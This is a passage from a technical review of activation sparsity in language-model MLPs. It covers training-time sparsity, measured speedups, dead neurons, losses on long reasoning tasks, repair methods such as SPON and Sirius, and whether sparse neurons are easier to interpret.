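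*BitSparse* keeps all the multiplications dense and compresses only the stored activations, using one bit per neuron to mark the nonzero values. It argues that earlier methods of skipping neurons don't carry over to training, because different tokens activate different neurons. At the 92.7% sparsity of Nemotron-H-8B, the compressed format takes about 2.2 bits per activation instead of 16. This cuts training memory per token by 30% and adds at most 1% to running time at practical sequence lengths. The model needs no sparsity penalty.

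*To 2:4 Sparsity and Beyond* (Madhyastha, Haziza and colleagues, 2026) changes the pattern of zeros to suit the Tensor Cores. Recent Nvidia GPUs can skip zeros if at most two of every four neighbouring values are nonzero. This 2:4 pattern makes a multiplication 1.4 to 1.5 times as fast in practice, but it skips only half of the values, while over 90% of the activations in the paper's squared-ReLU models are zero. A sparser pattern, Venom, makes multiplications six to seven times as fast, but groups of tokens have to share the same neurons. Madhyastha and colleagues therefore cluster the neurons, route each token to some of the clusters and place tokens that use the same clusters next to each other.

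On its own, the Venom pattern raised a 1-billion-parameter model's training loss from 2.758 to 2.789. The full method, which also makes the weights sparse, recovers the dense model's loss by finishing with dense training steps. The estimated training speedups, based on separate timings of the multiplications, are 1.35x for this model and 1.39x for one with 7 billion parameters. The second estimate doesn't fit the reported schedule, in which 38,000 of 48,000 steps are dense. Even if the sparse steps took no time, the speedup couldn't exceed 1.26x.

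### Speed and accuracy from 0.5 to 2 billion parameters

The Sakana and Nvidia researchers trained pairs of sparse and dense models on educational web text, using about 20 tokens per parameter. Both versions had ReLU in the gate, and λ was 0.00002 in the sparse one. They measured speed on H100 GPUs with sequences of 2,048 tokens, and accuracy on seven multiple-choice tests of science and common sense:

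| Parameters | Training tokens | Accuracy, dense and sparse | Forward speed | Training speed | Peak training memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 10 billion | 40.4%, 40.4% | +17.0% | −1.5% | −19.2% |
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 44.6%, 44.7% | +18.1% | +7.1% | −25.5% |
| 1.5 billion | 30 billion | 46.4%, 46.2% | +18.8% | +11.6% | −28.1% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 49.1%, 48.8% | +20.5% | +21.9% | +22.3% |

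The sparse 2-billion-parameter model used more memory because the researchers gave it a larger batch on each GPU. The larger batch may also explain part of the jump in its training speed. Energy use per token in the forward pass fell by 12% in the smallest model and 17% in the largest.

The average number of active neurons per MLP fell from 39 (0.7%) in the smallest model to 24 (0.4%) in the largest. The larger models have more layers of the same width, so the total number of active neurons across all layers rose from about 310 to 910. The larger models also trained on more tokens, which may be the main reason the average fell. Lomeli and colleagues cite earlier work in which sparsity depended on the amount of training data and hardly at all on model size.

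To see how much sparsity a model tolerates, the researchers trained the 1.5-billion-parameter version with eight values of λ. Without a penalty, 911 of the 5,632 neurons (16%) were active, which is 84% sparsity. The paper describes this as "more than 20% sparsity", possibly meaning that fewer than 20% of the neurons were active. At the highest λ, 0.0001, less than one neuron per MLP was active on average.

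Quality starts to fall when fewer than about 28 neurons per MLP (0.5%) are active. The recommended setting leaves 29 active, which is close to that limit. The main text reports essentially no drop in accuracy at λ = 0.00003, but a table in the appendix shows a fall from 46.4% to 44.8%.

Accuracy also makes sparsity look less harmful than the loss does. At the recommended setting, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's loss rose from 2.255 to 2.297, or 1.9%. On CommonsenseQA, one of the seven tests, every model scored between 18% and 23%, about what guessing among its five options would give, so that test can't reveal much damage.

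The dense baseline isn't quite the standard design either, but the appendix includes a SiLU version of the 1.5-billion-parameter model:

| Activation in the gate | Penalty | Active neurons | Loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SiLU | None | 5,632 | 2.240 | 47.1% |
| ReLU | None | 911 | 2.255 | 46.4% |
| ReLU | λ = 0.00002 | 29 | 2.297 | 46.2% |

The paper treats the first two losses as equivalent. The sparse model's loss is 2.5% higher than the SiLU model's, and its accuracy is 0.9 points lower. Most of the increase in loss comes from the penalty. Most of the drop in accuracy comes from the switch to ReLU, though accuracy differences this small could be due to chance.

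### Why 99% sparsity gives a 20% speedup

This is a gate-first scheme, so the MLP's arithmetic can fall by at most a factor of three. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the MLPs do just under 60% of all multiplications, and attention and the output layer do the rest. By Amdahl's law, cutting the MLPs' multiplications to a third would make the whole model 1.6 times as fast if every multiplication took equally long.

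The measured speedup is 1.19. Most of the difference arises because the MLP's dense multiplications are the work an H100 does most efficiently, so they take less of the running time than their share of the arithmetic suggests. In the runs with the strongest penalties, almost no neurons were active and the up and down projections took practically no time, yet throughput rose by only about 30%. This implies that these two projections took around 23% of the dense model's running time, and the whole MLP perhaps 35%. At the recommended λ, the kernels save 16% of the running time, about two thirds of what they would save if the two projections took no time at all.

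The kernels also need extreme sparsity to speed up the MLPs. In the model trained without a penalty, where 16% of the neurons are active, they made the MLPs slower.

MLPs without a gate speed up less. Their up projection decides which neurons are active, so the program must do one of two matrix multiplications in full, compared with one of three in a gated MLP. At the recommended λ, forward speed rose by 11.2% without a gate and 17.9% with one.

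Sparsity helps more on GPUs that are slower at dense multiplication. On an RTX PRO 6000, the dense multiplications took about twice as long as on the H100, while some of the sparse operations ran faster. The training speedups were significantly larger than on the H100 at every level of the penalty.

The forward speedup rises from 17.0% to 20.5% as the models grow, and the researchers conclude that the benefits grow with model size. But the rise may only reflect the MLPs' growing share of the multiplications. All four models have an output layer of the same size, so as the number of layers grows from 8 to 38, the MLPs' share rises from about 51% to 59%, enough to account for the increase in speedup. The trend therefore gives little reason to expect much larger speedups in frontier models.

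### Which tokens and layers use the most neurons

The researchers recorded activations for about a million tokens in the sparse 1.5-billion-parameter model. Among common tokens, those with the fewest active neurons were often parts of web addresses, such as "doi" and "nih", or the first part of a contraction, such as "doesn". The text after these tokens is easy to predict. Tokens with the most active neurons included "Vermont", "Greeks", "formaldehyde" and "enduring".

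The first few tokens of a sequence also activate far more neurons than later ones. The researchers suggest that the model does more computation where a token carries a lot of information or has little context before it. These correlations don't show what the additional neurons contribute.

The average number of active neurons also varies by layer. It is lowest in the first two layers and peaks around layer 6 of 28, compared with around layer 13 without the penalty. The busiest token in a layer often has more than ten times as many active neurons as the average, but the layer's speedup depends almost entirely on the average (correlation −0.996). A few busy tokens have little effect on speed because the GPU processes many others at the same time.

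Even the most active layers here use only a small fraction of their neurons. These layers are among the first ten, the only ones that Gemma 3n masks.

### Dead neurons

*Maxwell's Demon at Work* (2024) counts a neuron as dead only if it stays at zero on all the training data. The Sakana and Nvidia researchers count a neuron as dead if it stays at zero for a single training step of about a million tokens. By their measure, the recommended penalty kills over 30% of the neurons, most of them within the first billion tokens, and stronger penalties kill more.

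Dead neurons also appear in models trained without a sparsity penalty. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that over 70% of the neurons in some layers of OPT-66B never activated on a large, varied collection of text, but cautions that some may respond to very rare patterns.

In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, 30% of the neurons hold about 290 million weights, almost a fifth of the total. Deleting the dead neurons would also shrink the gate. *Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers* (2024) suggests removing such neurons after the first tenth of training, since a neuron that is unused by then is unlikely to become useful. But if so many neurons do nothing, a smaller dense model would be a fairer baseline for speed.

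The researchers tried two remedies on this model:

| Training method | Active neurons | Loss | Accuracy | Forward speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant penalty | 29 | 2.297 | 46.2% | +17.9% |
| Penalty introduced gradually | 108 | 2.293 | 45.9% | +1.9% |
| Dead neurons partly reset | 29 | 2.298 | 46.6% | +19.1% |

The gradual version used no penalty for the first 5,000 steps and then raised the penalty weight λ over the next 5,000. This prevented nearly all dead neurons, but the number of active neurons kept growing even though the final λ was 15 times the recommended value. Raising λ further made training unstable.

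After every training step, the other remedy finds neurons whose gate value was always negative. It multiplies their gate weights by 0.9 and adds 0.1 times fresh random values. This also prevented nearly all dead neurons and kept the model just as sparse. Accuracy rose by 0.4 points, but the loss did not improve, so the gain could be chance and the dead neurons may have done little harm.

### Small models, short training and no decoding

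A 2-billion-parameter model trained on 40 billion tokens is far from current practice. Google trained Spark Transformer, which is about the same size, on 50 times as many tokens. Longer training might help the sparse model adapt to the penalty, or it might help the dense model make better use of neurons that the penalty has made permanently inactive in the sparse one. The experiments also don't include mixture-of-experts models or any training after pretraining.

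All the inference timings are for forward passes over full sequences, which resemble prefill. They show that sparsity can save time in compute-bound work, where Lomeli and colleagues expected little benefit, but they don't measure generation speed. Decode might gain more, because with 0.5% of neurons active per token, 64 independent tokens would together need about 28% of the neurons. A gate-first program would then read about half of the MLP weights.

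## What sparsified models lose beyond perplexity

Most quality results so far are perplexities or averages over multiple-choice tests. Both can stay almost unchanged while a model gets much worse at writing long answers. On mathematical reasoning, sparse models have lost several times as much accuracy as on the usual short tests, and with one method they repeated themselves until they reached the length limit.

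### Why averages can hide the damage

Perplexity is calculated from the average log-probability that a model gives to the tokens of a text, but whether an answer is right depends mostly on a few tokens, such as the digits of an intermediate result. Suppose that one token in 100 is decisive, and that sparsity lowers the probability of the right token at those positions from 0.95 to 0.50 and changes nothing else. Perplexity rises by only 0.6%, for example from 6.00 to 6.04, but the chance of getting ten decisive tokens right in a row falls from 60% to 0.1%.

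Perplexity tests also use existing text. The model predicts each token from the correct earlier ones, so its own mistakes never enter the context. Many multiple-choice tests have the same limitation, because they only compare the probabilities of the listed options and the model generates no text.

When a model generates text, every token it writes becomes part of its input. Suppose that sparsity adds a 0.1% chance of a fatal error at each token, independently of the others:

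```
chance that n tokens contain no fatal error = 0.999^n

n = 20:  98%      n = 200:  82%      n = 2,000:  14%
```

A model that shows a 2% loss on a test with 20-token answers would fail on 86% of 2,000-token solutions. The 86% figure is too pessimistic for a model that notices its mistakes. If it corrects four out of five, its failure rate over 2,000 tokens falls to 33%. But errors may not be independent, since one wrong step can make another more likely.

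Losses also look small when scores are near chance, as with the 5% tolerance in the MoE tests in vLLM. On a four-option test, a fall from 35% to 32% is a relative loss of 9%, but it removes 30% of the model's accuracy above the 25% expected from guessing. Averaging over tasks can also hide a large loss on one of them, as with Falcon's seven-point drop on LAMBADA.

### How much sparsity keeps 99% of accuracy

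*Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (Szatkowski, Będkowski et al., 2025) sets a stricter standard than most earlier work, defining a model's critical sparsity as the highest sparsity at which it keeps at least 99% of the dense model's accuracy.

A top-p rule makes it possible to compare models without calibrating cutoffs. For each token, the rule keeps the smallest set of entries whose magnitudes add up to at least a fraction p of the total. In the first eight-neuron example, the total is 5.52, so with p = 0.9 the kept entries must add up to at least 4.97, and the three largest (2.40, 1.90 and 0.70) are enough. In the second example, the total is 1.56 and the rule keeps five entries, while a cutoff of 0.25 kept only one. The number kept depends on how concentrated the activations are, not on their overall size.

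Szatkowski and colleagues apply the same p to every layer, record the average sparsity and the accuracy, and repeat this for many values of p. The table gives critical sparsity in percent for some of their models, first for the base model and then for the version trained to follow instructions:

| Model | Neurons, by activation | Neurons, by gate value | Inputs to all three MLP matrices |
|---|---|---|---|
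| Gemma 3 1B | 50, 50 | 23, 23 | 35, 36 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 69, 79 | 42, 55 | 53, 61 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 74, 84 | 53, 68 | 66, 74 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 44, 45 | 27, 24 | 31, 33 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52, 62 | 28, 34 | 39, 44 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 71, 60 | 40, 37 | 50, 47 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 61, 60 | 37, 33 | 52, 52 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 66, 69 | 40, 41 | 59, 63 |

Ranking neurons by activation allows the most sparsity and ranking by gate value much less, which agrees with Cheon and Kang's results. Both schemes still read one or two of the three matrices in full, so the MLP in the base Llama 3.1 8B reads over 80% of its weights even after dropping 52% of its neurons by activation or 28% by gate value. Masking the inputs to all three matrices lowers this to roughly 61%, which makes decoding at most about 1.4 times as fast under Amdahl's law with f = 0.70. Szatkowski and colleagues put the practical limit on speedup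 from activation sparsity at 1.3 to 1.5 times.

Larger models usually tolerate more sparsity, and the paper concludes that frontier models will become sparser as they grow. Gemma 3 fits the trend well, but in Qwen 2.5 the 3B model tolerates more dropped neurons than the 32B one. The largest model tested has 32 billion parameters, so the prediction for frontier models is a long extrapolation. The 99% threshold also makes individual values noisy. A model that scores 70% can lose only 0.7 points, so a few changed answers can shift the result a lot.

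Instruction tuning can raise or lower the sparsity a model tolerates by up to about 15 percentage points. The tuned versions of Gemma 3 12B and 27B and Llama 3.1 8B tolerate more sparsity than their base models, but the share of neurons that Qwen 2.5 3B can lose falls from 71% to 60%. A developer who measures critical sparsity on a base model therefore has to measure it again after later training.

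Critical sparsity also varies widely between tasks. The clearest figures are for LLaDA-8B, a diffusion language model, which starts from a masked text and fills in the tokens over many steps:

| Task | Neurons, by activation | All inputs |
|---|---|---|
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 83% | 76% |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 81% | 78% |
| MMLU | 69% | 63% |
| C-Eval (Chinese exam questions) | 69% | 51% |
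| MBPP (short programs) | 67% | 59% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 63% | 46% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 56% | 32% |
| WinoGrande | 51% | 42% |

A sparsity level that is safe for PIQA would noticeably lower the score on ARC-Challenge. In the ordinary models, tasks with high scores tended to tolerate more sparsity, but the correlation was weak, so a developer can't predict the critical sparsity of a new task from its difficulty. The two programming tests also differ by 14 points. Chance probably explains part of that gap, because HumanEval has only 164 problems and 1% of its score is less than two problems.

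Because of this spread, Szatkowski and colleagues distrust cutoffs and predictors fitted to one collection of text. Averaging scores across tasks can similarly hide a loss on one task. If nine tasks start at similar scores and eight don't change, the ninth can lose 9% of its score before the average falls below the 99% threshold.

### Understanding a text and reasoning in steps

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Sirius*, had already found a sharp divide between kinds of tasks. They tested two ways of dropping half of the neurons. One keeps the neurons with the largest gate values for each token, much as CATS does. The other, Griffin, picks neurons while it processes the prompt and then uses the same ones for the whole answer, so it can also skip rows of the gate. These are the results for Llama 3 8B Instruct:

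| Test | Dense | Chosen for each token | Fixed after the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries (overlap with a reference) | 12.4 | 11.7 | 11.4 |
| Questions about a given text (CoQA) | 78.3 | 79.8 | 79.8 |
| GSM8K | 75.5 | 58.7 | 38.6 |
| HumanEval | 56.0 | 45.7 | 20.7 |
| MMLU, with written reasoning | 62.3 | 53.0 | 55.6 |

The sparse models could still answer questions about a text they were given, but they did much worse when they had to work through several steps or recall knowledge. Zhou and colleagues count summarising as a success, although the scores fell by 6% to 8%, which would fail the 99% standard. The losses on GSM8K and HumanEval were much larger.

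Larger models had the same problem. Llama 3 70B did worse on GSM8K than the dense 8B model when its active neurons were fixed after the prompt and about half of all weights were skipped, even though it still used at least four times as many parameters. For such tasks, a smaller dense model would be faster and more accurate. The result depends on the method, since TEAL at 50% sparsity lowered Llama 3 70B's score on a mixed set of tests by only about two points.

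Zhou and colleagues then read many of the wrong GSM8K answers. The sparse model usually took the same approach as the dense one until it miscalculated, took a wrong step or inserted a nonsensical statement, and then continued coherently from the mistake. When the dense model checked every token and replaced those to which it assigned low probability, replacing 6% of tokens recovered most of the lost accuracy, and replacing 11% recovered all of it. This supports the idea that a few wrong tokens cause most of the lost accuracy. But 11% of a 200-token answer is 22 tokens, which is more fatal errors than one would expect, so many of the replacements probably only changed the wording.

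### Long chains of reasoning

Reasoning models often write thousands of tokens of intermediate steps before they answer, so errors have more chances to accumulate than in a short GSM8K solution.

Szatkowski and colleagues did not test reasoning models in the first version of *Universal Properties*, but their results for other models led them to expect that reasoning models would benefit from sparsity. In the final version, presented at ICLR 2026, they compared the Instruct and Thinking models of Qwen3-4B. The Thinking model tolerated slightly more sparsity on GSM8K, and moderate sparsity slightly improved its score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. However, it lost accuracy faster than the Instruct model on a corrected version of MMLU. At high sparsity, its outputs grew longer, and many reached the length limit before it gave an answer.

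A higher limit might have recovered some of those answers, but longer outputs offset the time that sparsity saves. If the model generates tokens 1.4 times as fast but writes 1.4 times as many, the user waits just as long, even though speed in tokens per second has improved.

Results with harder problems are less encouraging. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *La RoSA*, the rotation method that RoShift builds on, tested two reasoning models made by training Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on outputs of DeepSeek-R1. The table compares the losses at 50% sparsity with those of the corresponding ordinary models on short tests:

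| Test | Llama, dense and sparse | Qwen, dense and sparse |
|---|---|---|
| Seven short tests, ordinary model | 70.1, 67.2 | 70.3, 69.1 |
| MMLU, ordinary model | 65.3, 58.7 | 74.2, 70.1 |
| MATH-500, reasoning model | 87.6, 78.8 | 93.4, 85.1 |
| GPQA-Diamond, reasoning model | 45.9, 41.2 | 43.9, 40.2 |
| AIME 2024, reasoning model | 40.0, 33.3 | 50.0, 43.3 |

Qwen loses just over one point on the short tests, but on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, its share of wrong answers rises from 6.6% to 14.9%. At 25% sparsity, both reasoning models lose between two and three points on MATH-500. AIME has only 30 problems, so the drop there is two problems for each model.

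These losses are still far smaller than the compounding example would give. Llama keeps 90% of its MATH-500 score. If its solutions average 4,000 tokens, that is about one additional fatal error per 38,000 tokens. Either sparsity rarely causes a serious error, or the models correct most of the errors it causes.

At 25% sparsity, Qwen's MATH-500 score varied only between 91.0 and 91.2 when *La RoSA* used instructions, Wikipedia or web pages as calibration text. This doesn't settle Szatkowski and colleagues' objection, because *La RoSA* uses the text only to choose its rotations and selects activations by top-k.

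### When several requests share a mask

*Batch-wise Adaptive Pruning* (Kim, Takashiro et al., 2026) tested TEAL at 50% sparsity on the same two reasoning models, with up to 16,000 tokens per answer. When the models processed one request at a time, Qwen's average score on five reasoning tests fell from 72.7 to 68.3, and Llama's fell from 71.3 to 63.5. On six short tests such as HellaSwag and PIQA, both models lost less than one point.

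With four requests in a batch, the program averaged their activations and used one mask for all of them. The reasoning averages fell sharply, to 14.3 and 10.4. On MATH-500, 96% to 99% of the answers from the four models tested ended by repeating the same fragment up to the length limit. In one case, the model reached the correct probability in a dice problem, 11/36, but kept repeating it without giving it as the final answer.

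TEAL's cutoffs caused much of this failure. TEAL calibrates them on single requests, and averaging changes the distribution of activations, so the same cutoffs no longer give the intended sparsity. The failure was also abrupt, with Qwen's MATH-500 score falling from 90.8 at a target sparsity of 40% to 11.2 at 50%.

Kim and colleagues' method instead uses top-k selection, chooses new neurons about every 20 tokens, and keeps a record of which ones mattered earlier. It also runs the dense model for a few tokens in each cycle to check which neurons are now active. With four requests, it scored 54.0 for Qwen and 34.5 for Llama, and fewer than 8% of its MATH-500 answers ended in loops. This is much better than TEAL, but Qwen still lost 19 points for a 1.14x speedup on an H200. Fixing the neurons after the prompt, as Griffin does, left Qwen with an average of 14.6, evidently because the useful neurons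 change during a long solution.

Work on related methods has found similar failures. *To Reason but Not to Stop* (2026) permanently removed weights from a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model. In a coding test with 10% of the weights removed, 3% of the classified answers never reached the end of their reasoning. That share rose to 38% with half the weights removed and to 100% with 60% removed. *Less Is More* (2025) studied methods that attend to only some of the earlier tokens. On AIME problems, these methods missed more of the important tokens as the output grew, even with settings that preserved accuracy on retrieval tasks. Neither result measures MLP activation sparsity, but both suggest that developers should test both whether a sparse model finishes its answers and whether those answers are correct.

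### Knowledge, confidence and refusals

Factual recall seems to suffer less than multi-step reasoning. Relufication left Falcon's score on trivia questions unchanged. In *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), removing 70% of the weights of Qwen3-8B reduced its GSM8K score from 87.6 to 28.1, while its recall of facts declined more gradually. A skipped step in a calculation does more damage than a missing fact because it also spoils everything that depends on it. Sparsity can still lower scores on tests of knowledge, however. Scores on the written-reasoning version of MMLU fell by seven to nine points in *Sirius*, and *Resting Neurons, Active Insights* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that TEAL at 50% sparsity lowered Llama 3 8B's score on medical exam questions from 58.9% to 50.1%.

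The evidence is mixed on whether activation sparsity makes models less truthful. Zhou and colleagues found that choosing neurons for each token often improved written answers on TruthfulQA, and they suggest that dropping less relevant neurons reduces false statements. But in Xu and colleagues' tests, TEAL lowered Llama 3 8B's score on the same benchmark from 54.0% to 40.1%. The two studies used different sparsity methods and scoring, so neither result establishes a general rule.

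A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. *Sirius* offers only indirect evidence on how sparsity affects calibration. Zhou and colleagues hoped to use the dense model whenever the sparse model's confidence was low, but the sparse model's confidence was often high when it made a mistake. They don't report whether it was more overconfident than the dense model.

LLaDA's critical sparsity for neurons was about the same on the Chinese exam benchmark C-Eval as on the English MMLU, though it tolerated less masking of the matrix inputs on C-Eval. Results could differ for rarer languages, since Chinese is a major training language for many models. Long prompts also need separate tests, because finding one sentence in a long document is a different task from writing a long solution.

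Direct tests of whether activation sparsity changes a model's refusals are hard to find, but there is reason to run them. *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) cites several studies in which removing 1% to 5% of a model's neurons substantially weakened its safety training but had little effect on its general abilities, a change that an ordinary benchmark would miss.

Those studies don't show that activation sparsity would have the same effect. Attackers look for the neurons that matter for safety and remove them on every input, whereas a sparsity method would keep these neurons if they respond strongly to a harmful request. The risk is greater if refusals depend on many small activations, or if the developer sets the cutoffs on text that contains no harmful requests. Batching could also cause problems, because when requests share a mask, one user's request can affect which neurons remain active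 for another's. A developer could test for these effects by comparing how often the dense and sparse models refuse the same harmful and harmless requests, both alone and in batches.

### Adding back a constant

Xu and colleagues try to repair sparse models without slowing them down. If the dropped values of an entry average 0.08, setting them to zero shifts the output in the same direction again and again. Their method, SPON, adds a learned constant vector α to the masked input of a weight matrix W:

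```
output = W × (masked input) + W × α
```

The second term is the same for every token, so the program can compute it once and store it as a bias. Training changes only α and brings the sparse model's predicted probabilities close to the dense model's. This takes one to two hours on four GPUs for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. For the last layer, Xu and colleagues show that the best α approximately cancels a weighted average of the error, with the most weight on errors that change the predictions. The part of the error that varies from token to token remains.

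At 50% sparsity, SPON recovers some of the quality that TEAL loses:

| Model | Perplexity: dense, TEAL, SPON | Loss recovered | Average of six tests: dense, TEAL, SPON | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 6.75, 8.34, 7.83 | 32% | 55.3, 47.5, 48.4 | 12% |
| Mistral-7B | 5.49, 6.00, 5.86 | 27% | 51.9, 47.7, 47.9 | 4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 8.99, 9.75, 9.26 | 64% | 57.7, 54.2, 54.8 | 17% |

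The repair looks several times as effective when measured by perplexity as it does by test scores. One reason may be that Xu and colleagues both trained α and measured perplexity on Wikipedia text. At 25% sparsity, Qwen3 with SPON had a slightly lower perplexity than the dense model, which suggests that α had partly adapted to that kind of text. When they trained α on web pages instead, the share of the perplexity loss recovered fell to 25% for Llama and 12% for Mistral. SPON barely slows generation, with Llama producing 64.1 tokens per second compared with 64.3 for TEAL alone. The six tests are multiple-choice, so they don't show whether the constant prevents errors from building up in long answers.

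### Letting the dense model correct the sparse one

Zhou and colleagues' repair, also called Sirius, acts on the generated tokens. A program that picks neurons as it runs already has the full model in memory, so it can use the dense model as an occasional checker:

1. The sparse model generates about 16 tokens.
2. The dense model processes them in one pass and replaces the keys and values that the sparse model stored for attention.
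3. If the dense model gives a token a probability below about 0.1, the program discards that token and everything after it, and the dense model supplies a replacement.
4. The sparse model continues from there.

Speculative decoding works in much the same way, but it accepts tokens more strictly so that the output follows the dense model's distribution. It is a poor fit here because the sparse model is too large to draft tokens efficiently. Zhou and colleagues calculate that with 16 drafted tokens and an acceptance rate of 89%, each pass would yield 7.8 tokens, and the program would read 1.45 times as many weights per token as the dense model alone. Sirius's looser rule keeps about 15 of every 16 tokens, which lowers that ratio to 0.71.

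With the set of active neurons fixed after the prompt, Sirius raised Llama 3 8B's GSM8K score from 38.4 to 70.5, compared with 75.4 for the dense model. Its HumanEval score rose from 20.7 to 52.4, compared with 56.1 for the dense model. Most of the improvement came from going back to discard bad tokens. On a fifth of the GSM8K problems, replacing tokens and stored keys and values without going back raised the score from 36.7 to 48.9, while going back and replacing tokens raised it to 65.9.

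The correction takes up much of the time that sparsity saves. On an A100, it reduced the sparse model's speedup over the dense model from 1.39x to 1.20x, and on the faster H100, from 1.30x to 1.12x. The corrected model is still about five points worse than the dense one at school maths. Szatkowski and colleagues cite speculative decoding methods that reach speedups of up to 4x without any loss of quality. They recommend combining such methods with sparsity, but only at sparsity levels that don't reduce performance.

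## Does sparsity make neurons easier to interpret

Sparsity reduces the number of neurons that affect a token, but this helps a reader only if each remaining neuron has a recognisable meaning, and many neurons in ordinary models don't. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such a neuron is called polysemantic, while one that responds to a single concept is called monosemantic.

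Training with extreme sparsity can make neurons much easier to describe, at least in a small model trained on children's stories. Models made sparse for speed usually keep a far larger share of their neurons active, and it is unclear how much of this benefit they get.

### Why a few active neurons might specialise

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition. A model has more concepts to represent than neurons, so it represents each concept with a combination of neurons and uses each neuron in many combinations. Concepts rarely interfere because only a few occur at a time.

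Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, expect neurons to specialise if an MLP has very many neurons and only a few can be active at once. A likely reason is that a neuron always adds a multiple of the same output vector. A neuron that responds to both citations and Korean text pushes the prediction in the same direction in both cases, and other active neurons have to cancel whatever doesn't suit the text. When only eight neurons are active, few are available to do the cancelling, so training should favour neurons whose output is useful on its own.

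However, a small set of neurons can still encode concepts in combination. Suppose an MLP has six neurons and two are active for each token. The layer could represent six concepts if each neuron stood for one, or 15 if each pair did. With pairs, a person who looked at a single neuron would see it activate for five unrelated concepts, although the pair identifies the concept exactly. With 8 of 8,192 neurons active, there are about 5 × 10²⁶ possible sets of active neurons.

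Representing concepts as combinations of neurons limits what the layer can output. The layer's output is the sum of the active neurons' contributions, so two concepts that share a neuron also share part of their output. With six neurons, for example, the outputs for the 15 possible pairs can't all be chosen freely, because they are built from the same six output vectors.

Small trained networks use codes in which features share neurons. *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) describes a network with 50 neurons that learned to apply ReLU to each of 100 input features, few of which were active at once. Each feature had a codeword, meaning a small set of neurons that responded to it, and the codewords overlapped.

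Features can share neurons even when a network has more neurons than features. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025) reports overlapping codes in such networks, and suggests that training finds them because they far outnumber codes that don't overlap. For example, there are 491,400 ways to give four features different pairs of neurons from a set of eight, but the features share no neurons in only 2,520 of these, or about one in 195.

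Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic raise a more basic objection. They trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out combinations of active neurons, but individual neurons were still polysemantic. They explain this with an example that has one neuron, which is either on or off, and four equally common features, A to D, that never occur together. Each feature determines the next token.

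| The neuron is active on | What the model can predict | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| A only | A with certainty, or an equal guess among B, C and D | (3/4) ln 3 ≈ 0.82 |
| A and B | An equal guess between two tokens in every case | ln 2 ≈ 0.69 |

Training favours polysemantic neurons because they give a lower loss than monosemantic ones. Bricken and colleagues conclude that changing the architecture can't make a language model fully monosemantic.

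The example depends on having too few neurons, though. With three neurons, the model could use one each for A, B and C, and predict D when none was active. The loss would be zero and every neuron would be monosemantic. The objection is therefore strongest for a model that must represent far more features than it has neurons, and weaker for a very wide MLP trained on simple text.

### Masking a finished model or training a sparse one

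The argument for specialisation is about training, so it doesn't apply when a cutoff or top-k mask is added to a finished model, because the neurons' weights stay the same. Such a mask removes weak activations, so a neuron is active on fewer texts and can look more selective than it is. Korznikov and colleagues note the same problem with SoLU, an earlier activation function designed for interpretability, which can hide a neuron's additional meanings without removing them.

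A mask applied during training also affects what neurons learn. A neuron learns mainly from tokens on which it ranks among the top k, so one that happens to rank highly on Korean text will learn mostly from Korean text, which could reinforce its specialisation. Relufication is an intermediate case because the neurons have already learned their roles but further training can still change them.

Making the weights sparse is another way to make a model interpretable. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, found reliable short descriptions for 10% to 15% of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse models, compared with under 2% in dense ones.

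### A small model with eight active neurons per layer

Korznikov and colleagues trained a 5-layer transformer on TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories written by GPT-4. Its MLPs have no gate:

```
y = V_out TopK(ReLU(V_in x))
```

They trained 35 versions, each on about 4.9 billion tokens. The number of neurons per MLP ranged from 256 to 16,384. The mask kept 8, 16, 32 or 64 of them, and some versions had no mask. The main model keeps 8 of 8,192 neurons, or about 0.1%.

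The interpretability test used 100 randomly chosen neurons. For each one, GPT-4o-mini read the texts that activated the neuron most strongly and wrote a description. It then used only the description to sort 20 new texts into ten that activated the neuron and ten that did not. The automated interpretability score is the share it sorted correctly, so guessing would give 0.5.

| Model | Neurons per MLP | Score | 95% confidence interval |
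|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, narrowest | 256 | 0.565 | 0.51–0.61 |
| Dense, same loss as the sparse model | 1,024 | 0.605 | 0.55–0.65 |
| Dense, same width as the sparse model | 8,192 | 0.667 | 0.61–0.72 |
| Sparse, 8 neurons active | 8,192 | 0.866 | 0.82–0.91 |

On average, a neuron's description was right for about 17 of 20 texts in the sparse model and 12 of 20 in the dense model with the same loss. Making the dense model eight times as wide raised its score by only 0.06, so most of the gain comes from the mask.

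Some of the gain may come from removing weak activations rather than from neurons becoming more specialised. A dense neuron may be slightly active on many texts that have little to do with its main concept, and some of these can appear among the ten active examples. The test reduces this problem by sampling stronger activations more often. Applying the top-8 mask to the already trained dense model of the same width and scoring it again would separate the two effects more directly. If the score stayed near 0.67, training with the mask would account for the gain.

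Korznikov and colleagues also looked at 20 random neurons by hand and found a specific concept for each. One responds to planning verbs such as "discuss" and "brainstorm", another to loud noises, and another to the lesson a character learns at the end of a story. Many of these concepts are narrower than what people would normally call a concept, such as the colon or dash that comes just before a story reveals something surprising.

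*Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* lists several properties that researchers call monosemantic: a neuron might respond to a coherent set of inputs, reliably detect a concept, have a short accurate description, play a single causal role, or be hard to split into smaller parts. A neuron can have one of these properties and lack another. The automated score measures how well a short description works, but provides little evidence about a neuron's causal role.

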